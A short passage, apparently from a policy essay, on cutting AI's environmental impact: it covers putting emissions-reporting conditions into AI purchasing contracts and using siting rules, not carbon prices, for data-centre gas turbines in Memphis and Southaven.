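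A university or other organisation can make emissions data a condition of its next AI contract without waiting for a law. Garland and Heneghan note that Google Cloud already gives customers emissions data for their own use of Gemini through its programming interface, while Microsoft's emissions dashboard for its office software leaves out Copilot, its AI assistant. BSR suggests also asking providers where their data centres are, how they buy electricity, how they cool their machines and what they plan to improve. One university, with its 14 tonnes of emissions, will not persuade a large provider to change, but a national purchasing group or a government might.

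Siting rules are the right way to deal with the turbines in Memphis and Southaven, because no carbon price would have protected the neighbours from air pollution. These rules work best as conditions that a developer must meet, such as pollution controls, limits on drinking water use and payment for grid upgrades. A permanent ban protects one place, but the next town then faces the same dispute. If a state imposes a pause, it should set an end date and use the time to write those conditions.
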